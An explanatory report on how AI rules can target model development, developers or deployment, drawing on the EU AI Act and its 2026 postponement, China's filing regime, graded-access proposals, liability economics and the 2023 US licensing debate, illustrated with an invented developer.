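# Licensing development, qualifying developers and regulating deployment: how AI rules can be divided into tiers

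## What AI rules can control: training, the developer and deployment

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence at three tiers: development, the developer, and deployment. Development rules apply to the training of a model, which is a program whose behavior comes from numbers it learned from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Developer rules apply to the company that trains the model, whatever it is building. Deployment rules apply to the release and use of the finished product.

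The choice of tier matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Few companies can build one. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, conservatively put the cost of developing a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Many more organizations use such models than make them. American debate long focused on whether the law should regulate the models or their uses, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the large companies instead.

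### One model, from plan to hospital

Larkfield, an invented company based in California, plans to train a larger model than any it has built before. At the planning stage it has a budget, a contract for chips and a collection of text, but no model to test. A development-tier rule would require Larkfield to tell a regulator about the training run, or wait for permission, before starting it. The regulator could judge only by what Larkfield knows in advance, and one of the few hard facts at that point is how much computing the run will take.

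Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most of them have gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a collection that approaches the whole internet. Post-training then adjusts the model's behavior, for instance by rewarding good answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the standard view once put roughly 99 percent of training compute in pretraining. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected its share to grow. The total also depends on what is counted. If Larkfield uses an older model to write practice text for the new one, or restarts a failed run from a saved copy, a law has to specify whether that work counts. Inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions, is a separate quantity. It can also raise performance. OpenAI's o1, released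 in 2024, does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on an answer.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Suppose Larkfield runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run takes about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed rather than the total number of operations. The two are easy to confuse, and Ball and Ramakrishnan at one point describe a bill's threshold in operations per second when the bill counted total operations.

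When the run ends, Larkfield holds the model weights, the many billions of numbers that training has adjusted. They are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. Anyone who has the files and enough hardware can run the model without Larkfield's knowledge, and can also train it further to remove the refusals that Larkfield built in. Theft of the weights is therefore a serious matter for a regulator, and so is publication, because no one can recall files that strangers have downloaded.

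Larkfield now tests the model, for example to learn how much it would help someone attack a computer network. Meanwhile, its engineers start using the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. This is internal deployment, which a law can easily fail to cover. Permission to train was granted before the run and may carry no conditions that outlast it. A rule on release does not apply yet. Rules of the developer tier do cover this stage, because they apply to everything the company does, including how it guards the weights, which employees may use a half-tested model, and what it reports when something goes wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan give two examples that have little to do with any model's properties, namely how a developer handles secret new algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems.

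The deployment tier begins when Larkfield releases the model. Larkfield can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it cut off a customer who abuses the model. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight and gives up that control. The typical rule in this tier is a conduct rule, which sets a duty about how a company releases, offers or uses a model but does not require prior permission. Suppose a hospital in Rotterdam buys access and uses the model to help its doctors read scans. The hospital is a deployer, and it may have duties of its own, such as having a doctor check each result. A rule at this point can take account of patients and scanners, which a rule on the training run could not do because Larkfield did not yet know that anyone would use the model for radiology.

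The line between developer and deployer is less clear than the story suggests. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI law, adopted in 2024, calls the developer the "provider" and puts heavier duties on it than on the deployer. Its rules for AI systems also set apart a "high-risk" class. According to Hacker and colleagues, a deployer can become a provider under the Act by putting its own name on an existing high-risk system, significantly modifying such a system, or using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, such as medical diagnosis. On that reading, the Rotterdam hospital could take on a provider's duties without having trained anything.

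Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on one's own data, is harder to classify. Hacker and colleagues find two readings of the Act. Under the first, any fine-tuning makes the hospital a provider, with duties limited to what it changed. Under the second, the hospital becomes a provider only if its change alters the model's risks. They favor the second reading, though every organization that fine-tunes a model would still have to test whether it had made the risks worse. California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer. A spending threshold gives certainty but misses cheap modifications that make a model much more dangerous.

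### Five instruments, from disclosure to ban

At any tier a government also has to choose how hard to press. The instruments below run from the least restrictive to the most.

| Instrument | What the law requires of Larkfield | May Larkfield go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information, such as its safety policy or test results | Yes |
| Notification | Tell the regulator what it is doing or plans to do | Yes, without the regulator's consent |
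| Audit | Let an outsider check its conduct against a standard | Yes, though it may have to correct what the auditor finds |
| License | Obtain permission first | Only once the regulator agrees |
| Ban | Refrain from the activity | No |

The largest step is from audit to license, because under a license the work has to wait for the regulator's approval, however slow that is. Under a duty to notify, Larkfield can carry on while officials read the file. The details can change this ranking, since a license that an office grants within a day to anyone who fills in a form restricts less than an audit that ties up the engineers for six months.

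A government can use any of the five instruments at any of the three tiers. For example, it could license a training run, Larkfield as a company, or the sale of Larkfield's model to hospitals. A call for "AI licensing" is therefore vague unless it includes what would need the license.

### Which companies a law covers, and which may operate

"Qualifying developers" has two meanings, which lead to very different laws. It can mean the developers a law applies to, as determined by a scope criterion such as annual revenue or research spending. It can also mean developers that have shown they are fit to do the work by meeting a qualification requirement, which might concern their security, their finances or the competence of the people in charge.

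Road law has both scope criteria and qualification requirements. A rule on rest breaks may apply only to trucks above a certain weight. That weight is a scope criterion, and lighter trucks are exempt from the rule. The driving test is a qualification requirement, and anyone who fails it may not drive. Similarly, a company outside the scope of an AI law has no duties under it, while a company that fails a qualification requirement has to stay out of the business.

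Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should cover companies based on criteria such as their total yearly spending on AI research and development or on computing. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, and a criterion of this kind could trigger anything from disclosure to a license. The criterion and the duties can also belong to different tiers. For example, SB 1047 used training compute, a property of the model, to decide what it covered, and then required the developer to write a safety plan and take reasonable care.

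### Rules before harm, or liability after it

The five instruments mostly work before anyone is hurt. A government could instead let Larkfield proceed and make it pay for the damage it causes. The classic economic account of this choice, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* by the Harvard legal scholar Steven Shavell (1984), names four factors: which side knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer.

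A related paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three into a formula. A party spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when the party chooses the x that minimizes

x + p(x)h,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. But suppose the party owns only y, and victims sue with probability q. Under liability alone it will minimize

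x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. If Larkfield could cause $10 billion of harm, owns $2 billion and would face suit half the time, it takes the care that would suit a harm of $1 billion.

In the model, a regulator can order more care, but it doesn't know how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard to fit the average risk. Parties that pose little danger then spend too much on care, and the dangerous ones spend too little. Regulation works better when low assets or rare lawsuits badly weaken liability, or when the parties are similar enough for a single standard to fit.

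At the deployment tier, the knowledge factor mostly favors liability. The Rotterdam hospital knows its patients and equipment, while a regulator writing rules for every user of the model does not. Conduct rules can still work there if they allow for the differences between a hospital and a travel agency. A common standard would fit frontier developers better, because they are few and do broadly similar work. Shavell also extends his model to cases where the regulator knows something about the harm that the parties do not. Regulation can then correct for parties that underestimate the danger. A government with secret intelligence about weapons programs might know more than Larkfield about such a danger. Before training, however, neither the government nor Larkfield knows much about what the model will be able to do, which makes it hard to write a detailed standard for the development tier.

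The case for rules at the earlier tiers is stronger when a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the "judgment-proof problem", in which an injurer that cannot pay in full takes too little care and engages too much in the risky activity. A misread scan injures one patient, and a hospital can usually pay for that. A model that helped someone bring down a power grid could cause more damage than its developer could pay for. One remedy Shavell lists is to require a minimum level of assets from anyone who takes part in the activity, which for AI would be a qualification requirement at the developer tier. Liability insurance is a less certain remedy, because it weakens a company's reason to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful the company is and set its premium accordingly.

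Whether victims are likely to sue depends on whether they can trace the harm. A patient in Rotterdam knows which hospital treated her, and the hospital has assets in the country. Hacker and colleagues note that a state can enforce its rules far more easily against local deployers than against developers abroad. Someone who loses his savings to a faked voice on the telephone may never learn which model produced it. This factor favors liability for deployers and rules that apply before harm occurs for developers, especially those whose weights circulate freely. Courts could in theory make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. Shavell shows that if injurers pay in only a fraction q of cases, damages of h/q, where h is the harm, restore the right incentive. Larkfield, which owns $2 billion, would then face a judgment of $20 billion.

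Liability can reduce administrative costs because courts mostly act only after harm occurs. Under negligence, where an injurer pays only if it took too little care, a court examines conduct after an accident, while a regulator checks it whether or not one happens (Shavell 2012). The saving is greatest at deployment, where a regulator might otherwise have to inspect thousands of hospitals, banks and schools. It is much smaller for frontier developers, since there are only five to ten of them. Lawsuits are expensive when they do occur, and some of the estimates cited in Shavell (2008) put administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

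Negligence has another gap that matters for the development tier. It governs how carefully a party acts but mostly not how much of the activity the party undertakes, and Shavell mentions research and development as an example of conduct that courts would find hard to include in the negligence standard. A court could decide whether Larkfield tested its model properly but would have trouble deciding whether Larkfield should have trained the model at all. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays however careful it was, does restrain the amount of activity, provided the injurer can pay.

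These factors favor prior rules where one company could do harm far beyond its assets, and liability where harms are smaller, traceable and varied. Shavell thought that existing law already roughly followed this pattern, with ordinary accidents left mainly to lawsuits and serious hazards to health or the environment controlled directly. He also thought a government could use both, and in the 1983 model this is usually best. The required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because liability pushes the riskier parties to do more than the minimum. If low assets or rare suits weaken liability too much, this no longer works, and the standard alone must ensure enough care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, likewise concludes that lawsuits after the event cannot prevent every harm and must be combined with regulation.

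### The proportionality test

Shavell's factors help a government choose a kind of control. Whether a particular rule goes too far is a separate, legal question. Under EU law, a proportionality test determines this, and it binds the Union's own regulators. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out the test's three steps, which require a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced.

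Suppose the EU banned gas heaters in homes to prevent deaths from carbon monoxide. The ban would be suitable if it served the aim of the law behind it, achieved at least some of that aim, and did so consistently. A ban that exempted old heaters would probably fail this test if old heaters caused most of the deaths.

The ban is necessary if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. It would fail at this step if a compulsory alarm in every home saved as many lives, but it would pass if alarms saved only half as many, because they would not then count as an alternative.

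The last step is balance, where the ban fails if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. A ban that meant replacing the heating in millions of homes to prevent two deaths a year would probably fail, even if nothing milder could prevent those deaths. Regulators have some discretion at each step when the answer depends on complex evidence that a court could not assess any better in hindsight, so a judge would be reluctant to redo the estimate of how many lives the alarms would save.

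## Rules for deployment, from the EU proposal of 2021

Deployment has the oldest rules of the three tiers. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the job a system does and the way people use it. This fitted the products of the time fairly well. For example, a bank that bought a credit-scoring program in 2021 knew what the program would be used for.

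### Four classes of use

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, sets out four classes. The top class consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on "nudification" apps and similar systems, is due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

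A system can qualify as high-risk either as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as the software in a surgical robot, or by serving one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

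The next tier down carries transparency duties. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) summarizes the rule as people's right to know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at something it generated. All other systems fall into the minimal-risk class, and *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) gives spam filters and video games as examples. For this class, the Act does little more than encourage voluntary codes of conduct.

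### A hiring program under the Act

Suppose a software firm in Lyon sells a program that reads CVs and gives recruiters the top five candidates for each vacancy, and a supermarket chain in Porto buys it. Employment is on the Annex III list. The European Commission's worked examples class this kind of program as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is the main input to their decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 follow the same principle that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose and so doesn't change its class.

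Some tools for a listed use are exempt because they have little influence on the outcome, and others are not covered by the list. The Commission's recruitment examples show how it makes these distinctions.

| Tool | Class | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs for recruiters | High-risk | The ranking is a primary input to the decision |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement | High-risk | It affects who learns of the vacancy |
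| Gives applicants a risk score from a background check | High-risk | It profiles people, which rules out any exemption |
| Books interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Confirms an applicant's bar membership | Exempt | The answer is yes or no |
| Looks for bias in past, anonymized hiring decisions | Exempt | It does not affect current applicants |
| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Not on the list | The employer has no control over it |

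The advertisement example shows how far the class stretches. Nobody has applied yet, and the system only decides whose screen the advertisement appears on.

The Lyon firm is the first to assess the risk of its own product. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the legislator defined the risk classes but left providers and deployers to assess the risk of each system, often against abstract criteria. If the firm concludes that its program is exempt, it must still register the program in an EU database, so that an authority can find the claim and dispute it. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

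As a provider, the firm has the longer list of duties. It has to manage risks over the program's whole life, which for a CV ranker would include checking whether it marks down people who took parental leave. The firm also has to examine its training data, write technical documentation, build in record-keeping, give the chain usable instructions and design the program so that a person can oversee it. The program has to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before the sale, the firm has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the program against all these requirements. After the sale, it has to keep monitoring the program's performance.

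The supermarket chain has fewer duties. According to Compliance Kit's *High-Risk AI under Annex III*, a workbook for companies, deployers must keep the program's logs, inform their employees and, where the Act requires it, assess the effect on fundamental rights. The chain also has to help its staff learn to use AI competently. Most of this takes little work compared with the provider's duties, but it depends on the provider having fulfilled them, since a recruiter can't question a ranking that comes with no explanation.

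In most cases the provider also checks its own compliance. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, predicted that most applications would very likely be open to self-assessment. Outside assessors are involved mainly on the product route, and there only where the product's own law requires them. National authorities supervise the market afterwards. The AI Office, part of the Commission, takes over if one company built both the hiring program and the general-purpose model underneath it, with some exceptions, or if the program belongs to a very large online platform.

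Compared with the five instruments, the rules for the high-risk class fall between an audit and a license. The Lyon firm must complete the assessment before it can sell, but it usually won't need an official's approval.

### The postponement of 2026

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to its recitals, compliance had become a heavier burden than the legislators expected because of delays to the national authorities, the arrangements for assessing conformity, and the technical standards that would set out in practical detail how providers should comply.

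According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the Commission's proposal of November 2025 tied the start of the rules to the arrival of the standards, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final law instead has fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. But if the standards are delayed again, the Lyon firm will be in the same position as in July 2026.

According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, the amendments left the Act's existing bans and its duties for general-purpose models in force. The transparency duties mostly began on schedule in August 2026, though providers of generative systems already on the market have until 2 December to mark their output. The amendments also narrowed the product route. A component now counts as a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if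 its failure could endanger health and safety. Software that merely makes a machine more convenient to use does not count.

The same law added a ninth ban, which shows that legislators can apply even a ban at deployment. It covers systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the recitals, it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. Providers may not market a system meant for such material, or one that will foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the rule only by using a system for that purpose. The legislators defended the ban as proportionate, citing its limits to realistic depictions and lack of consent, and its standard of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards for systems with other purposes. A ban on training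 image models would have been much harder to defend as necessary, because nearly everything those models produce is lawful.

### Are the classes too rigid, and who verifies them?

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites two critics of the Act. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the Act's risk classes are predefined and inflexible, and that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny. Sandra Wachter blames industry lobbying for broad exemptions from the high-risk class.

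The criticism that the classes are rigid is partly right. The Commission can amend the Annex III list, but a system's class depends on its type of use, so a CV ranker for a bakery with ten employees falls in the same class as one for a national railway. The Commission's hiring examples are stricter about exemptions than Wachter's criticism would suggest, since they exempt little beyond clerical work and reviews of past decisions. It is unclear whether providers will read the rule as strictly when they classify their own products. Companies can already use online tools for this classification, and *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) describes earlier research, based on a draft of the Act, which found early evidence that practitioners can classify their own systems.

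Self-certification is the more serious weakness. It spares the government from inspecting every system, but it relies on the assessment of the firm with the most to gain from a favorable result, and the amending law does not change this.

Levy and Perl add the objection that neither the AI Act nor the main American and Chinese frameworks specify a numerical limit for acceptable risk. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 per hour of operation. Nobody has set such a limit for hiring programs, so a conformity assessment can confirm that the firm tested for errors but not that the error rate is acceptable.

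They propose that a public authority fix an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the program's true failure rate, and the program passes if the bound is below δ. For the CV ranker, a tester might make small changes to each of n randomly chosen CVs, such as a different layout, and score how often the program's verdict flips. The scores average out to an estimated failure rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, that estimate misses the true rate by t or more with a probability of at most

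2 · exp(−2nt²).

The tester needs about 18,400 CVs to be 95 percent sure of an error below one percentage point. That number is practical, and the test requires no access to the program's internals. But it measures only random failure, so a ranker that marked down every applicant from one neighborhood, whatever the layout of the CV, would score very well.

Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite criticism, that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only bought the EU time. She and Ebers disagree about how much the law should demand, but the postponement satisfies neither of them, because the same duties will apply to the same listed uses in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, and providers will still mostly check their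 own compliance.

### China: filing before a public launch

China also regulates deployment, but requires an official review instead of self-certification. Interim measures in force since August 2023 apply to generative AI services, which produce text, images or other content. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. An application that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration with the local office.

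In practice, the procedure called "filing" works more like a license than a notification. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a report on a press conference in Beijing, presents two months as an improvement and attributes it to one-on-one guidance from officials. A provider would not need such guidance if it only had to send a notice.

By 31 October 2026, providers in China had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registrations for 955 applications or functions, according to the latest official count, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (20 November 2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 and 435 for the end of 2025, so both lists grew by about 500 in ten months. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa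 registrados* (2026) points out that these are not counts of models or companies, since one model can power many services. Every launched application must display the name of its model and a filing or registration number, so users can check whether it is legal.

A list this long is fair evidence that prior review need not stop a market from growing, at least where officials want it to grow, but it is weaker evidence on safety. Chinese providers also have to respect "core socialist values", and Levy and Perl observe that China grades risk mainly by a system's power to shape political discourse, while the EU looks at harm to individual rights. The supermarket's CV ranker is high-risk in Porto, but a Chinese employer's in-house ranker would probably need no filing, because it has no public audience. China is stricter about chatbots for the general public, which need clearance before launch,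 whereas a European provider mostly has to make sure that users know they are talking to a machine.

Even with review before release, the regulator still has to police the market. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a national campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026. Products and filed services are different units, but the gap between 14,000 products and 1,245 filed services suggests that much of the market breaks some rule.

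### Graded access: stronger models for vetted users

The EU and China both regulate services according to what they do. A third approach is to base access on the user, giving people stronger capabilities only after they have shown who they are and why they need them. Developers have done this voluntarily for years by selling access through an interface and cutting off abusers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, September 2026) proposes that public bodies run such a system for everyone.

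The paper calls its three grades tiers, although all of them are classes within deployment. "AI for Learning" gives students and the general public deliberately limited models that anyone may download or use anonymously. "AI for Exploration" is for researchers and businesses, who register, identify themselves and accept terms that tighten as the models get stronger. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" is only for vetted organizations with a legitimate need. They use it through a controlled interface that logs what they do, and the operator can withdraw access at any time. The weights stay private.

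A regulator would assign a system to a class by four criteria: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes in the field where people use it (D), and a combined indicator of declared purpose and demonstrated safety (S). Each criterion gives a value from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, offers its new model as a tutor for schools. That declared purpose would put the model in class 1. But if the model can also act for long periods on delegated authority, its autonomy puts it in class 3, regardless of the declared purpose.

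Toh and Jain also write down how wide access should be. Let X run from 0, where nobody has access, to 1, where anyone may download the model anonymously. The permitted maximum is

B = max{X : R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max}.

R is the expected harm, R_max is the most harm the regulator will tolerate, and K is the control the operator still has, which shrinks as access widens. The regulator therefore widens access until expected harm reaches R_max. The principle is clear enough, but the procedure is incomplete because the paper gives no method for estimating R and no value for R_max. Levy and Perl found the same gap in the laws. The indicator S is also awkward because it combines a declared purpose, which can only move a system into a stricter class, with proven safety, which is supposed to widen access.

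Graded access would help with dangers from a capability itself, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. It would do very little for a job applicant whom the Lyon program wrongly rejects. Business automation belongs to the middle tier of access, so the supermarket chain would register, get access and rank CVs as before. Graded access and the EU's classes of use are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

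Toh and Jain concede that their scheme concentrates control of powerful models, that weights leak, and that some developers in some countries will publish theirs regardless. They claim only that uncontrolled copies would become rarer and more expensive. The scheme also depends on classifying models in a trustworthy way. Developers could classify their own models quickly but without independent verification, while legislators could set thresholds with more authority but slowly and imprecisely. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute.

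### The case for regulating use alone

Some writers hold that the deployment tier should be the only one. An early 2026 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, argued this on the grounds that model weights can be copied freely and nobody can recall them. If so, a rule on models restrains developers who obey it but not people who already have the files. A rule on deployment is easier to enforce against a bank or a hospital, which has an address, a regulator and a good deal to lose.

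The programmer Jeremy Howard made a related argument two years earlier, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. He argued that a model's creator can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, just as the maker of a web browser or word processor can't. If the law makes creators liable anyway, only big companies with large legal teams will dare to build general-purpose tools. Howard would regulate applications in fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

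Both arguments have force against rules that hold a developer responsible for everything done with its model, but less against a duty to test a model or guard its weights from theft. The fact about copying has also led to different conclusions. *IEEE Spectrum* concludes that it makes rules on models futile, while Toh and Jain conclude that the strongest weights must never become public. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es takes a position in between. It argues that each rule should bind whoever controls the decision in question, which mostly means rules on products and their use. But because a release is irreversible, it would let a government block one in rare cases, on extraordinary evidence that no other safeguard could prevent a serious danger in time.

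Whether to regulate a model's release or its use depends partly on timing. A rule on release can work before the weights are published, when one company may hold the only copy. After that, rules on use are most of what remains. The argument for regulating use because weights can't be recalled is therefore sound for models that are already out, but it doesn't settle how to regulate models that haven't been released.

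Regulating use is not necessarily lighter than regulating models. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* cites another writer's argument that rules based on use or risk sound market-friendly but often end up far broader in scope. The Commission's employment examples support this. Besides software that ranks CVs, its high-risk class includes a law firm's software for assigning work to associates, a tutoring platform that suspends teachers with poor ratings, and a ride-hailing company's pay formula. A rule on frontier models would affect a handful of developers and none of these businesses.

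### General-purpose models have no single intended purpose

Under the 2021 scheme, a system cannot be classified without a purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still begins every classification with the purpose the provider specifies. This is easy for the Lyon program but harder for Larkfield's model, which can rank CVs, draft contracts, tutor children and write code. When Larkfield trained the model, nobody knew which of these uses its customers would want, or what others they would think of.

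Suppose a manager at the supermarket chain skips the Lyon program, pastes a hundred CVs into Larkfield's chatbot and asks for the best five. The use is still high-risk. As Hacker and colleagues read the rules, the chain becomes the provider and takes on the full list of duties, most of which it cannot meet because it knows nothing about the training data. The 2026 amendments are meant to fix this by requiring the original provider to share documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing with the new one. But according to Mondaq, this duty does not apply if the original provider expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, which Larkfield might be able to do with a sentence in its terms of use.

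Other uses are not on the list at all, such as someone at home asking a chatbot for help with a computer virus. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes part of the problem to the Act's somewhat artificial distinction between a model, which it treats as a component, and a system, which it treats as a particular setup for certain uses. The Act defines a "serious incident" only for systems, so the definition fits poorly if the danger comes from what the model can do in any setup.

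This uncertainty does not mean that regulators should check models earlier. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the same uncertainty is a problem for testing before release. A regulator would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet, which the commentary calls "practically impossible". It recommends continuous evaluation of models in real use. That would be a better deployment rule than a one-time certificate, but it would still begin only at deployment, too late to prevent any harm a model does before release.

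During negotiations on the Act, the drafters began to treat general-purpose models separately. The final text regulates these models whatever their use, and sets stricter rules for those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

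## The case for licensing AI development, 2023

The EU was still negotiating its rules for general-purpose models when the US Senate heard a stronger proposal. On 16 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT, a senator asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how he would regulate AI. Altman wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Under such a rule, Larkfield would have to wait for an official's consent, whereas the Lyon firm with its CV ranker mostly checks its own work. Others also called for licenses in 2023, but they disagreed about whether a product, a company, a release or a training run should need one.

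### Unlawful until justified

The idea of licensing AI predates ChatGPT. In May 2022, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2022) proposed in *From Transparency to Justification* that the law presume high-risk models unlawful until their developers justified them. The fuller version, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023), builds a licensing system on that presumption.

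Malgieri and Pasquale argue mainly that penalties after the fact come too late and are too small. Companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and a lawsuit can run for years before it sets a precedent. A late ban can also do harm. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, and then against ChatGPT, which distressed some users who had come to depend on these products. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but by then it could only choose between two harms. A review before launch would have taken place before anyone depended on the products.

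To get a license, a provider would have to show that its system met standards of security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. The EU's draft AI Act already required an assessment before sale, but Malgieri and Pasquale wanted a public authority to authorize systems and the public to see the justification, or at least a summary. License fees would help pay for the regulator. They conceded that the scheme might look unworkable when companies of every size use AI, so they would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies. For example, they suggested that a duty to demonstrate fairness and accuracy could apply once a system affects more than a million people. That threshold would make the scheme easier to run, but the duty would apply only after a product had spread, which is the problem they saw in Italy.

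This license would apply to the deployment tier. Larkfield could train any system without permission and would need a license only to sell one for a high-risk use.

### The Senate hearing and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Altman's proposal applied earlier, starting at development. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a threshold of capability. This wording leaves open whether developers would need permission or would only have to notify the government. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Altman thought the threshold should depend on what a model can do, for example whether it could help create new biological agents.

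Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, saying that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear plant because a commission has to license it. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing records Altman agreeing that AI tools should need a license too. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses and no new agency. When pressed on whether producing AI tools should require a license, she said some potentially should. The scientist Gary Marcus asked for independent safety evaluations, similar to clinical trials, before companies released models widely.

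In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a framework for a law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists five pillars in the framework, the first of which is a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The others cover legal accountability, national security, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

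Summaries of the framework differ on what the license would have been for. *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes registration for companies that develop sophisticated models or models for high-risk situations. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, describes registration for development and a license for deployment. To get the license, a company would have to test its models before deployment, manage their risks, control the quality of its data, report incidents and submit to audits. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes licensing the developers themselves. A bill would have had to specify which tier the license applied to, which a framework could leave open. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed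 proposal ready by the end of the year, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

A bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham announced in July 2023 was clearer about who would need a license. It would have required dominant platforms, including generative AI companies, to get a license to operate, and it defined dominance by monthly users and annual sales. As Guha and colleagues point out, OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT, so a test based on market size would miss a newcomer with a powerful model.

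Licensing also had support outside Congress. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the institute and another campaign group, Encode Justice, backed a federal licensing regime similar to Blumenthal and Hawley's, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

### Surprising abilities, weak safeguards and fast copying

None of these proposals explained in much detail why a government should step in before a model is released. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the argument for doing so. The paper's 24 contributors came from universities, research institutes, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not necessarily all agree with every claim.

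The paper concerns general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. It includes models not yet known to have such abilities because many of its safeguards have to be in place before anyone knows whether a model has them.

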